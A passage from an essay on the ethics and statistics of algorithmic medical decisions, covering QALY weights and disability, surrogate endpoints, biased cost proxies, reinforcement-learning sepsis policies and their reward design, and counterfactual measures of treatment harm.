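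Using patients' own ratings would help disabled people in some respects but not in others. If a state has a weight of $h$, an extra year in it is worth $h$ QALYs, while replacing a year in it with a year of full health gains $1 - h$. A higher weight therefore makes prolonging disabled people's lives more valuable and treating their disabilities less valuable.

The new UK table has had a similar effect, because its weights are higher on average and span a narrower range. Suppose a drug raises a patient's weight from 0.5 to 0.8 on an old table and from 0.65 to 0.85 on a new one. The yearly gain falls from 0.3 to 0.2, while the value of an extra year in the worse state rises from 0.5 to 0.65. Researchers re-scored 39 past decisions by NICE, which advises England's health service on which treatments to fund. The QALYs gained rose by 12.5% on average for cancer drugs and fell by 37.5% for drugs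 that improve life with other diseases but do not prolong it, according to *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026), an announcement by ISPOR, a society of health economists.

NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) acknowledges that the new value set will probably disadvantage some disabled people. The drugs that became less cost-effective included treatments for migraine, psoriasis and ulcerative colitis. NICE adopted the value set anyway in August 2026, reasoning that it reflects current preferences and better methods, and that committees can use other measures where EQ-5D works badly.

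### Harris's objection

The philosopher John Harris argued that QALYs discriminate against old people, disabled people and people with rare, expensive diseases. Suppose two women need the same scarce drug, which would give each of them ten more years. One uses a wheelchair, and her quality of life is weighted at 0.6. The other can walk, and hers is weighted at 0.9. A system that maximised QALYs would give the drug to the second woman, because she would gain nine QALYs rather than six, even if both wanted equally to live. Savulescu (2025) explains in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* that Harris thinks a life has value because the person living it values it. On this view, the two women have equal claims to the drug and should have equal chances of getting it. Harris's main limit on this equality is a "fair innings" of about 70 years, up to which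 everyone's claim is equal.

Utilitarians, who want to produce the most benefit overall, reply that equal chances can be very wasteful. If a rescue boat has time to reach either a lifeboat with one sailor or a lifeboat with five, equal treatment seems to require tossing a coin, but only 2 of 109 people surveyed by Savulescu and colleagues chose to. Contractualists, who ask what rule people would accept if they didn't know who they would turn out to be, also favour saving the five. Someone who could turn out to be any of the six sailors would then have a 5 in 6 chance of survival instead of 1 in 2. Savulescu adds that on Harris's view a baby with trisomy 18, who would probably die in childhood anyway, should have the same chance of a donor heart as any other child.

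These are good arguments for counting lives, and perhaps years. They do much less to justify the quality weight, which the woman in the wheelchair objects to. The lifeboat example doesn't consider how well the sailors can walk. A contractualist might still prefer a rule that favours years in good health, but someone who knew about the rating gap would have reason to distrust weights based on ratings by people who had never lived with the disability.

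Schneider makes a related charge that the QALY is ableist because it allows for states worse than death. In the English sample, Cheng and colleagues found that 1.2% of adults scored below zero, or worse than death, on the new UK table. An extra year in that state counts as a loss, although these people lived in ordinary households and the questionnaire had no question about whether they wanted to go on living.

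Harris's objection applies mainly to systems that allocate beds, drugs or organs, because a machine that advises a single patient isn't choosing between patients. Negative weights are a problem even for a machine that advises one patient. If it only maximised QALYs, it would recommend against saving the life of a patient whose health state had a negative weight, whatever the patient wanted.

### Surrogate endpoints

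It can take years to find out how long and how well patients live, so researchers often rely on a surrogate endpoint, an earlier measurement they expect to predict those outcomes. In the 1980s, for example, doctors gave many heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, because patients with frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs saved lives. Its investigators tried the drugs on each patient and selected those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. They then randomly assigned 1,498 of these patients to encainide, flecainide or a placebo. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that, over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. By the surrogate measure, the drugs had worked in all 755 patients, so a machine that learned to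 reduce extra beats would have prescribed the drugs.

The same problem appeared, less dramatically, in the ACCORD trial of diabetes treatment. High blood glucose damages the heart and blood vessels, so lowering it aggressively seemed likely to help. The investigators randomly assigned 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease to one of two targets for HbA1c, which reflects average glucose over the previous two or three months. The intensive group aimed for less than 6% and the standard group for 7.0–7.9%.

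Intensive treatment lowered glucose, with median HbA1c settling at 6.4%, compared with 7.5% with standard treatment. But 257 patients in the intensive group died, compared with 203 in the standard group, which was almost the same size. The investigators stopped the intensive treatment after about three and a half years. It had reduced non-fatal heart attacks, and the reason for the extra deaths remains unclear. Even so, a machine built to lower HbA1c as far as possible would have chosen the more dangerous treatment. Modern insulin devices mostly aim to keep glucose within a range, which is more sensible but still a proxy.

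Some surrogate measures do predict benefit to patients. Lowering blood pressure prevents strokes, which is why the woman with the repeat prescription takes her tablet. But researchers know this from trials that counted strokes, and a plausible mechanism would not have been enough to establish it.

### Health-care cost as a proxy for need

An algorithm can have a similar fault if its designers train it to predict the wrong thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined software that US hospitals used to select patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The software predicted each patient's future health-care costs, because its designers assumed that sicker people cost more.

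The software predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. However, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally sick white patients, partly because they had poorer access to care. Their lower spending made them look healthier than they were. Among patients whose scores automatically qualified them for the extra help, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of this group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The disparity arose even though the designers had deliberately left race out of the inputs.

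The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own national data. Together with the researchers, it tried a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the disparity by 84%. In 2024 the US government issued a civil-rights rule that requires hospitals and insurers to look for decision tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or disability, and to try to reduce the risk of discrimination. The rule is useful, but it focuses on a tool's inputs, while the main fault in 2019 was in what the software predicted. A much more capable model could make the same mistake if its designers trained it on billing records and treated its predictions as a measure of need.

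### Three gaps between a number and a benefit

Cost was an inaccurate measure of need, just as fewer extra heartbeats were an inaccurate sign that a patient on flecainide was safer. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't fix this, because a model trained on ten times as many bills would only get better at predicting bills. Designers have to check the proxy against the outcome they care about and replace it if the two don't match.

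A measure can also be accurate on average and wrong for a particular person. The public's average weight for life under treatment A is 0.6, but a patient might give it 0.4. The forecast of four years is also an average. Better medical data might improve the forecast for someone like him, but the only way to find out what weight he would give life under treatment A is to ask him, or someone who knows him well if he can't answer.

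Even a perfect measure of a patient's health would leave out part of their well-being. EQ-5D has no question about friendship, faith or a granddaughter's wedding, and *Well-Being After Severe Brain Injury* warns that we can't infer a particular change in well-being from a change in health.

A QALY total also sums the value of each moment of a life, but people don't always value their lives that way. Loewenstein and Ubel describe an experiment in which respondents compared patients who died after a month in intensive care. Respondents could shorten a patient's healthy life in exchange for a better final month, such as one with less pain or more support for the family. If the worst state has a weight of −0.567, even a perfect final month can add only the equivalent of about 1.6 months of full health. Yet the median respondent gave up more than seven months of healthy life for a single improvement.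 Either the respondents made a mistake or the end of a life matters more than the number of days it lasts would suggest, and a more precise weight for the final month would not settle which.

### The case for measuring anyway

The usual alternative to a flawed number is a clinician's judgement, which also relies on weights, but unwritten ones. In *Physicians' perceptions of people with disability and their health*, a survey of 714 US physicians, 82.4% said that people with significant disability have a worse quality of life than others. In *Patient and healthcare professional perceptions of colostomy-related problems*, 156 surgeons, nurses and other professionals ranked how badly various problems affect patients, and about half gave rankings that matched the patients' own poorly.

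People who refuse to use QALYs can still decide who gets treated by weighing the same things without writing the weights down. Savulescu recalls inquiries at two London hospitals into allegations that staff had steered children with Down syndrome away from heart surgery. During the pandemic, British doctors used "frailty" to decide who should get a ventilator, which Savulescu regards as a proxy for how likely a patient is to survive, for how long, and with what quality of life.

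The best argument for numbers is that other people can check and correct them. Because the old and new weights were both public, researchers could re-score NICE's past decisions and identify the patients who would lose out. Nobody could do the same for thousands of consultations in which doctors had rated life in a wheelchair as worth less without saying so. Asking each doctor to be fairer might help, but the effect would be hard to check.

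A flawed table or algorithm can do more damage than a bad doctor because it may affect every patient in a country. It is easier to correct than a doctor only if someone has other data to compare it with. Obermeyer and colleagues could expose the bias because the hospital had kept diagnoses and test results as well as bills. If it had recorded only costs, the software would have looked accurate.

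## Learning treatment from outcomes

The hospital software that wrongly used cost as a measure of need only ranked patients, and people then decided what to do for them. A system trained by reinforcement learning chooses the treatment itself. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a move from predicting what will happen to deciding what to do about it. The designer awards points for good outcomes and deducts them for bad ones, and the system learns from experience which treatments earn the most points, without being told which are right.

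### States, actions, rewards and policies

Suppose a woman is in intensive care with sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs, and her blood pressure is dangerously low. Her doctors can give her fluid through a drip, or a vasopressor, which raises the pressure by narrowing her blood vessels. Every few hours they have to choose new doses. Too little treatment starves her organs of blood, while too much fluid can collect in her lungs. Reinforcement learning describes her treatment with four terms:

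- The state is her condition at one moment, as far as the hospital has measured it.
- An action is a treatment decision, here a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor.
- The reward function is the formula that scores states or outcomes.
- The policy is the rule that says which action to take in each state.

A dose matters mainly for what it does to her chances later, so the system works backwards from the end. Suppose survival earns 100 points and death costs 100. A state from which 90% of patients survive is then worth 80 points (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100), and one from which 40% survive is worth −20. If 60% of patients like her reached the better state after a vasopressor and the rest reached the worse one, the vasopressor is worth 0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 20 = 40. If only 40% reached the better state after fluid, fluid is worth 20, and the system would choose the vasopressor. In general, the value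 of action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr].$$

Here $T$ is the share of patients who moved from $s$ to the next state $s'$ after that action, $R$ is the immediate reward, and $V(s')$ is the value of the next state if the system keeps choosing well. The discount factor $\gamma$, just below 1, makes later rewards count slightly less.

Researchers train medical systems on past records because learning by trial and error, as a chess program can, would put patients' lives at risk. Doctors often disagree about doses, so the records include patients in similar states who received different treatments, along with what happened to them. In principle, the system can combine the best decisions of many doctors into a policy that none of them followed. This works only if the patients who received different doses were otherwise alike, which they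 may not be, because doctors don't choose doses at random.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They developed it on 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital. For each patient they collected 48 variables, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results, in four-hour blocks covering up to three days. A clustering algorithm sorted the blocks into 750 groups with similar measurements, and each group became a state. Fluid and vasopressor each had five dose levels, including none, which gave 25 possible actions. The system earned 100 points when a patient survived for 90 days and lost 100 when a patient died. As a precaution, it could choose only among treatments that doctors had used fairly often.

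Komorowski and colleagues excluded patients if doctors had withdrawn their treatment, because the doctors' decisions no longer aimed at survival. This makes statistical sense, but it means the AI Clinician learned nothing about when to stop treatment.

They then had to estimate how well the new policy would work from records of patients whom doctors had treated in their own way. This is called off-policy evaluation. Their method, weighted importance sampling, gives a patient more weight the more closely her actual treatment happened to follow the new policy. At each step it multiplies her weight by

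$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_1(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

which is the probability that the new policy would give the dose she received, divided by the probability that doctors would. If doctors gave the recommended dose to 30% of such patients and the policy would give it to 99%, her weight more than triples. If her doctor instead chose another common dose, her weight can fall to less than a thousandth of what it was.

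The estimate can therefore depend on very few people. A typical case lasted about 14 steps. If doctors and the policy agreed half the time, independently at each step, only about one patient in 16,000 would receive treatment that matched the policy at every step.

Komorowski and colleagues tested the policy on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive care units. They used survival in hospital as the outcome because 90-day survival was not available. The doctors' treatment had an estimated value of 56.9 and the AI Clinician's 84.5. If one ignores the discount, those values correspond to survival rates of about 78% and 92%. An improvement that large is somewhat suspicious, because new sepsis treatments had failed to reduce deaths in 10 to 15 years of trials.

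The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Patients received vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have received them 30% of the time under its policy. Deaths were least common among patients whose doses were close to its recommendations. Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* (2018) reported that the system had matched or beaten the doctors' decisions 98% of the time. But no doctor had used its advice to treat a patient, so all of these comparisons relied on estimates.

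### The dispute over the results

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed that in most versions of the model, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors. They wrote that this "does not pass the smell test" and blamed the evaluation method. When patients die despite excellent care, their deaths count against the doctors, but barely count against the AI Clinician if it would have treated those patients differently. A policy can therefore score well by disagreeing with doctors in the hardest cases.

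Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the no-drug score comes only from patients who received no drugs, and these were the healthiest. The AI Clinician gives more vasopressor than doctors do, so its high score can't come from withholding treatment. Their reply explains the odd result, but they also concede part of the objection with it. If the method judges different policies on different patients, one policy may score higher because its patients were healthier. They acknowledged that off-policy evaluation is very difficult.

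They also reported that when their model simulated the doctors' policy, it predicted a death rate of 22.47%, almost exactly the real 22.5%. This is good evidence that the model reproduces what happened under the doctors, but much weaker evidence about what would have happened if they had chosen other doses.

Jeter and colleagues also tried to rebuild the system, using 5,366 patients who had all received both fluid and vasopressors. In one case, their version advised no treatment for much of a 15-hour stretch in which the patient's blood pressure was below the recommended minimum. Komorowski and colleagues answered that this was a different model, trained on a small part of their data, and that one hand-picked patient proves little. The patient's doctors had apparently tolerated very low pressure for more than ten hours, which suggests that the case was unusual.

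The criticism of the four-hour blocks is stronger. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a doctor gives a vasopressor, all within one block. The block's average may then look normal, and the system may learn that people with normal blood pressure benefit from vasopressors. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours was coarse and called it an initial compromise.

The two sides also disagreed about the reward. Jeter and colleagues wanted to reward the system for keeping blood pressure in a safe range, since that is what the two treatments do. Komorowski and colleagues replied that treatments which improve such numbers have sometimes worsened survival, and that they had chosen 90-day survival because "this is what matters to patients". They were right to distrust short-term numbers, but survival is only one of the things that matter to patients. Their reward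 was the same for a patient who was back at work on day 90 and one who would never leave a nursing home.

### Later tests

Komorowski and colleagues always described the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that needed testing on new patients. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a "passive evaluation" of the system in working hospitals. According to FindATrial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations*, this was an observational study at two sites with an expected enrolment of 15. A second study, XP2, was to run the system in real time in intensive care. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2* lists it as not yet recruiting, though the entry may be out of date. According to the trial directory Syfrah, XP2 is also observational and excludes patients who are not for full active care, so they are missing from both the test and the training data.

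Studies like these can establish whether the software copes with live data and whether its advice looks sensible, but it would take a randomised trial to establish whether following the advice saves lives. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), other researchers used 24 patient scenarios to study the system's influence on doctors. The University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician* describes a project on the system's safety.

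A more recent comparison partly supports Jeter and colleagues. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, applied the AI Clinician's method to newer records from the same Boston hospital. In 2.34% of its decisions, the method recommended a high dose of vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high, while doctors did this in 0.19% of theirs. Misleading four-hour averages would produce this kind of error, although they may not be the only cause.

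### Points for getting better

A reward that comes only at the end says little about which of the many earlier decisions helped. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way. Wu and colleagues use a formula whose design dates from 2017:

$$r = -0.125 \times \Delta\text{SOFA} - 2 \times \tanh(\Delta\text{lactate})$$

SOFA is a score for organ failure, and lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, so lower is better for both. Δ means the change over one four-hour step, and tanh converts any number to one between −1 and 1. If the woman's SOFA score falls by 2 and her lactate by 1, the step earns 0.25 + 1.52, or about 1.77 points. Survival adds 15 points and death subtracts 15, so more than eight such steps would be needed to match the reward for survival. The system also loses 0.025 points when organ failure does not improve and 10 for breaking treatment guidelines.

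The coefficients contain judgements that a doctor might not notice. A two-point fall in the organ-failure score earns no more than a fall in lactate of about 0.13. The formula also favours slow improvement in lactate. A fall of 4 in one step earns about 2.0, but a fall of 1 in each of four steps earns about 6.1 in total. If a patient's lactate rose by 4 in one step and then fell by 1 in each of four steps, the net reward would be about 4.1, even though her lactate ended where it started. Nobody would choose this flaw deliberately, but it may never matter in practice, because the pattern would be hard to produce on purpose and the reward for survival is much larger.

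The omissions are more serious. The formula contains no term for:

- pain, fear or confusion
- disability after discharge, or a new need for dialysis
- what the patient hoped to do with the rest of her life
- whether she consented to the treatment

The system gains 15 points at the end of a hospital stay if the patient survives, whether she walks out or goes home unable to wash herself. It gains the same 15 points if she had refused intensive care and her doctors kept her alive anyway. If they had respected her refusal and she had died comfortably, it would have lost 15 points.

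Wu and colleagues also found that models with extensive medical knowledge can still overtreat patients for the sake of short-term improvements. They gave general-purpose language models a simulator that predicted how a patient would respond to each dose. The models often gave too much treatment in order to raise blood pressure immediately. Emergency-medicine experts confirmed overdosing failures in 7.1% to 10.3% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 0.8% for a smaller model that Wu and colleagues had trained specifically for the task.

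Designers sometimes leave the health outcome out of the reward. *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence* (2026) describes a pilot programme of pelvic exercises for men who leak urine after prostate surgery. The system earned rewards when the men completed tasks and kept to the programme, because leakage changes too slowly to guide it from day to day. This was a cautious choice for a small pilot, but a more powerful system with the same reward might become very good at keeping men exercising whether or not their leakage improved.

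### medR and the trouble with survival

Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) argue in *MEDR* that survival is a poor training signal even if survival is the designer's only goal. A robust patient can survive bad treatment, and a very sick one can die despite excellent treatment, so training on survival can reward bad decisions and penalize good ones.

Their method, medR, asks language models to write reward functions and then selects among them. Each function gives the patient's condition a health score, $\Phi$, and rewards the change in that score minus a cost for the treatment:

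$$R = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) - \lambda C(a)$$

The health score is higher when measurements are close to normal, and it gives less weight to old measurements, since a normal heart rate from 12 hours ago is weak evidence of the patient's current condition. The penalty $C(a)$ rises with the intensity of treatment, and $\lambda$ sets how much that penalty counts. Rewarding the change in a single score also closes the lactate loophole almost completely, because a recovery only restores the points lost when the patient's condition worsened, however many steps the recovery takes.

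Xu and colleagues compared medR with a survival-only reward on three intensive-care tasks. The table gives the estimated value of each policy, and higher numbers are better.

| Task | Doctors | Survival-only reward | medR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | −54.5 | −45.3 | −12.4 |
| Ventilator settings | −56.9 | −31.1 | −19.0 |
| Dialysis dose | −87.6 | −35.0 | −34.7 |

The survival-only reward did clearly worse on the first two tasks and about equally well on dialysis. But a different language model wrote the scoring formula behind all these numbers, so the comparison partly measures how closely two language models' definitions of good care match. Xu and colleagues also checked how often each sepsis policy agreed with the doctors of patients who survived. The rates were close, at 25.4% for survival only and 27.7% for medR.

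They warn that "Simply maximizing survival may move the patient away from wellbeing". This is plausible, because a reward based only on survival does not penalize invasive treatment, and in their experiments the hand-designed rewards tended to produce higher doses than medR did. But they did not measure patients' well-being. Their own reward uses normal measurements, achieved with little intervention, as a proxy for it, which brings back the problem of surrogate endpoints.

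Xu and colleagues also shortened the period that counts as survival. In the survival-only comparison, they counted treatment as a success if the patient left intensive care alive. They argue that a system shouldn't be held responsible for a death 60 days later, which is reasonable if the aim is to assign credit fairly. But this measure would also count treatment as a success if the patient died on a ward the week after leaving intensive care, which is hardly a success for the patient.

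### Rewards from doctors' notes

Another approach is to learn the reward from what doctors write about their patients. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, used data from 25,370 intensive-care stays. A language model scored each case from 1 to 5 based on the patient's discharge summary. Scores of 1 and 2 were for patients who died, 3 for survival with a poor outcome, 4 for partial recovery and 5 for good recovery. Three clinicians independently scored 150 of the summaries, and the model's scores agreed with theirs about as well as theirs agreed with each other.

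Tan and colleagues then compared patients in pairs and trained a reward function to give the better case the higher total. If $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the two totals, the probability that the first case is the better one is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{e^{R_i} + e^{R_j}}.$$

A one-point lead, for example, means a probability of about 73%. The finished function scores each combination of state and dose, so the policy can recommend a treatment without a discharge summary.

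The learned reward correlated more strongly with recovery than a survival-only reward did, but slightly less strongly with death. Its correlation was 0.48 with days free of organ support, compared with 0.38 for survival only, and 0.59 with where patients went after discharge, compared with 0.41. For death, the correlations were −0.57 and −0.64. The advantage on discharge partly results from the design, because the language model could read the destination in the summary and had instructions on how to interpret it. When Tan and colleagues shuffled the scores among patients, the correlations nearly disappeared, so the training procedure alone did not create them.

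They also trained policies on the different rewards and checked how patients fared when doctors departed from each policy. A departure of one standard deviation from the policy based on notes was associated with 0.84 fewer days free of organ support in the first week, the largest difference for any of the rewards. It was also associated with about 62% higher odds of death, similar to the roughly 65% for the survival-only policy. The pattern was similar but weaker in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam. These associations don't establish that the departures harmed patients, because doctors may depart from a policy when a patient is sicker than her measurements suggest.

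The notes include things that survival doesn't measure, such as complications and lasting disability. But doctors write them, mostly for other doctors, and record a patient's pain or hopes only if they think them worth recording. The language model agreed with three clinicians, which means that it scores summaries much as clinicians do, but the patients might have scored them differently. Most US physicians in the survey mentioned earlier thought that people with significant disability had a worse quality of life than others, and a reward learned from notes could easily reflect that opinion.

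Under the scoring instructions, a plan for hospice, comfort care or no resuscitation with no escalation of treatment "strongly favors" a score of 3, which is lower than the score for survival with serious continuing illness. If the 82-year-old with failing kidneys developed sepsis, recovered and went home to a hospice nurse as he wished, his case would probably count as a poor outcome. A sudden death also scores lower than a long, expected decline. That ranking makes sense for judging the treatment, because a sudden death is more likely to have been preventable, but many people would reverse it when judging what is good for a dying patient.

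### Two ways to fail a patient

A learned policy can fail statistically, when the system draws the wrong conclusion about which treatments achieve its target, or morally, when it correctly learns how to achieve the wrong target. More data may reduce some statistical failures, but it can't correct a wrong target, as with the hospital bills.

Confounding is the most familiar statistical failure. Doctors notice that a patient is grey and clammy and give her a vasopressor, but don't record her colour. If such patients die more often, the records will make the drug look dangerous. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) reviews causal methods alongside reinforcement learning. Causal methods are designed to correct for confounding, but they are less reliable when a relevant factor wasn't recorded.

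Rare outcomes also make learning harder. The AI Clinician's training data contained 2,635 deaths, but 750 states and 25 actions make 18,750 possible combinations. Even if every step of every fatal case counts, each combination has only about two such steps on average. Off-policy evaluation adds more uncertainty, because the patients whose treatment best matches a new policy may be few and unusual.

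*Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to adjust doses of herbal medicine for a chronic bowel disease, shows both kinds of failure. The statistical problem is that higher doses went with greater improvement in the records, but sicker patients received higher doses more often and probably had more room to improve. Giving everyone the highest dose had an estimated value of 0.864, higher than every other policy, but only because this score ignored the burden of treatment, including needless medicines for people who were already well. A policy that took the burden into account scored 0.552. A designer who had not thought to subtract the burden would have had no statistical reason to reject the highest-dose policy.

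The two failures need different tests. A randomised trial could establish whether a sepsis policy prevents deaths, since chance rather than a doctor's judgement would decide who received it. But if the trial counted only deaths, a policy would pass even if it left survivors with lives they didn't want. To detect that, researchers would have to ask patients beforehand what they hoped treatment would achieve, and ask the survivors some months later how they were living.

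## Building in the duty not to harm

Most people who accept a duty of non-maleficence think it is worse to kill a patient than to fail to save one. A trial that counts only deaths can hide this difference, because a patient who dies of her disease and a patient whom the treatment kills count as one death each. A machine that maximises average survival will therefore treat the two deaths as equally bad.

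### Two drugs with the same survival rate

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, describe a disease that kills half of the people who have it if they go untreated. Drug A saves 60% of those who would otherwise die and kills nobody. Drug B saves 80% of them, but it also kills 20% of the people who would have recovered without it. For every 100 patients, the results are:

| | The 50 who would die untreated | The 50 who would live untreated | Survivors |
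|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 30 live, 20 die | 50 live | 80 |
| Drug B | 40 live, 10 die | 40 live, 10 die | 80 |

A machine that maximised average survival would have no reason to prefer either drug. Richens and colleagues think doctors would favour A, because all 20 deaths on A are due to the disease, whereas B kills ten people who would have survived without treatment.

They express the difference as counterfactual harm, the amount by which an action leaves a person worse off than a stated alternative would have. Let $U_a$ be how well a patient fares with treatment $a$, and $U_0$ how well she would fare with the alternative, or default, which here is no treatment. The expected harm and benefit are

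$$h(a) = \mathbb{E}[\max(0,\, U_0 - U_a)], \qquad b(a) = \mathbb{E}[\max(0,\, U_a - U_0)].$$

The maximum prevents one patient's gain from cancelling another's loss. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, A has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while B has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, which is why average survival cannot distinguish them. A harm-averse machine would instead maximise

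$$b(a) - \lambda\, h(a),$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on harm. (Richens and colleagues write this weight as $1+\lambda$, so their $\lambda$ starts from zero.) A scores 0.3 whatever the weight, and B scores $0.4 - 0.1\lambda$. Any weight above 1 therefore puts A first.

A large weight is dangerous when B is the only drug available. At $\lambda = 5$, B scores −0.1, so the machine would give no drug, although B would raise the number of survivors from 50 to 80. It would let 40 people die whom B could have saved, in order to avoid killing 10 others.

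Sometimes caution sacrifices much less benefit. Richens and colleagues applied their method to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a statistical model of trial data. The dose with the greatest average improvement was 19.3 mg a day, and weighting harm very heavily lowered the chosen dose to 17.3 mg. Reducing the dose could cut expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the average improvement. However, harm here meant only that a patient's symptoms were worse than they would have been without the drug, so the calculation ignored side effects.

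The result also depends on the default. Suppose a hospital already gives everyone B, and A can save only people whom B would save too. Switching to A would rescue the ten people B kills but lose ten whom only B can save. With B as the default and any weight above 1, the machine would stay with B. The same rule would choose A in a hospital that gave nothing before. Richens and colleagues sensibly suggest comparing a medicine with a placebo and a negligent decision with standard practice, but choosing the default is still an ethical decision that data can't settle.

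### What trials cannot show

So far we have assumed that we know whom each drug kills, but we can seldom learn this from a trial. Each patient receives one treatment, so nobody sees what would have happened to her on the other. As *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) explains, researchers learn the range of outcomes with and without treatment, but not which outcomes belong to the same person.

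Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, give the limits of what we can infer. If a share $m_0$ of patients survive untreated and $m_1$ survive with treatment, the share $h$ whom the treatment kills must satisfy

$$\max(0,\, m_0 - m_1) \le h \le \min(m_0,\, 1 - m_1).$$

With 50% survival untreated and 80% treated, $h$ lies anywhere from 0 to 20%. It is 0 if the 20 people in 100 who die on the drug would have died anyway, and 20% if all of them would have lived without it. Drugs A and B both fit these results. A larger trial would not show which drug it is, since it would only measure the 50% and the 80% more precisely.

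Ben-Michael and colleagues sort patients into four groups, for whom treatment is useful, harmful, harmless (they live either way) or useless (they die either way). An asymmetric utility makes the loss from a harmful treatment larger than the gain from a useful one. In this trial the benefit must be $0.3 + h$, so the machine's score for the drug is

$$0.3 - (\lambda - 1)h,$$

and nobody can calculate it without knowing $h$.

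One response is to assume the worst, that $h$ is 20%. The machine then refuses the drug at any weight above 2.5, even if the drug is A and harms nobody. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this kind of rule "overly cautious" in one of their examples. They also consider minimising the largest possible regret, meaning the shortfall from what a fully informed decision-maker would have achieved. Under that rule, the machine would give the drug up to a weight of 4. So at a weight of 3, whether patients get a drug that raises survival by 30 percentage points depends on which of these two reasonable rules the designer prefers.

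Researchers can narrow the range if they find a group that does worse on treatment. If survival among people with a certain gene fell from 60% to 45%, the drug would have to be killing at least 15% of them, and doctors could stop giving it to them. *Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?* (2026) offers a useful reading of the bounds that does not depend on counterfactual harm, as limits on how much better a doctor could do by choosing whom to treat than by treating everybody. In our trial, perfect selection would add between 0 and 20 percentage points to survival.

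### The case against counterfactual criteria

In *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) contrast this approach with what they call interventionist harm, where a treatment is harmful if patients with the same known characteristics do worse on average with it than with the alternative. Researchers can measure this in an ordinary trial.

Their most direct objection to counterfactual criteria is that more people will generally die under them. Suppose a drug saves 45 of the 50 who would die and kills ten of the others, so that 85 survive. At a weight of 2 it scores 0.25, less than A's 0.3, so the machine would choose A and five more people would die. Defenders can answer that the criteria are meant to allow this, because some deaths are worse than others. Sarvet and Stensrud reply that a patient almost never learns which of the four groups she belonged to,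 so nobody can check whether the policy achieved its aim. They also doubt that the counterfactual approach matches medical ethics. Doctors who use a treatment that trials have found as good as the standard one are taking due care, even though some of their patients would have done better on the other. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, go further and call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided".

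Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl replied with an invented example, which Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) analyse in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*. In a trial, a treatment cut the death rate among men by 28 percentage points. By adding records of men who chose for themselves whether to take it, Mueller and Pearl deduced that the treatment would kill 21% of men. Sarvet and Stensrud showed that they could locate the harm from the same records without counterfactuals. The treatment raised the death rate by 70 points among men who would have declined it, about 30% of the total, and lowered it by 70 points among the rest. They also proved that, with data like these, both approaches detect harm in exactly the same cases. This proof answers Mueller and Pearl's point about detecting harm, but it doesn't tell us how to choose between A and B if no known characteristic identifies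 the people B kills.

In *Russian roulette*, Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) question giving extra weight to causing harm. Suppose you must play Russian roulette but may swap a gun with a 1 in 6 chance of killing you for one with a 1 in 7 chance. If the two outcomes are independent, there is a 6/42 chance that swapping saves you and a 5/42 chance that it kills you. If a death caused by swapping counts twice as much as a life saved by it, the score for swapping is $6/42 - 10/42$, which is negative, so the weighting leads to the absurd conclusion that you should keep the more dangerous gun.

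They contrast it with a choice between two snakebite antidotes. The current one fails in the 1/6 of people who have a certain genetic condition, and the new one fails in the 1/7 who have a different condition. The numbers are the same in both cases, but switching antidotes would kill particular people whom the old one would have saved, so some reluctance to switch is easier to understand. When the outcome depends purely on chance, Gelman and Mikhaeil would first work out each person's probability of survival and then compare the options. Likewise, if drug B's deaths come from an inherited intolerance, the drug kills ten particular people. If survival is a matter of luck for everyone, each patient has an 80% chance on either drug, and it is hard to say who is worse off with B.

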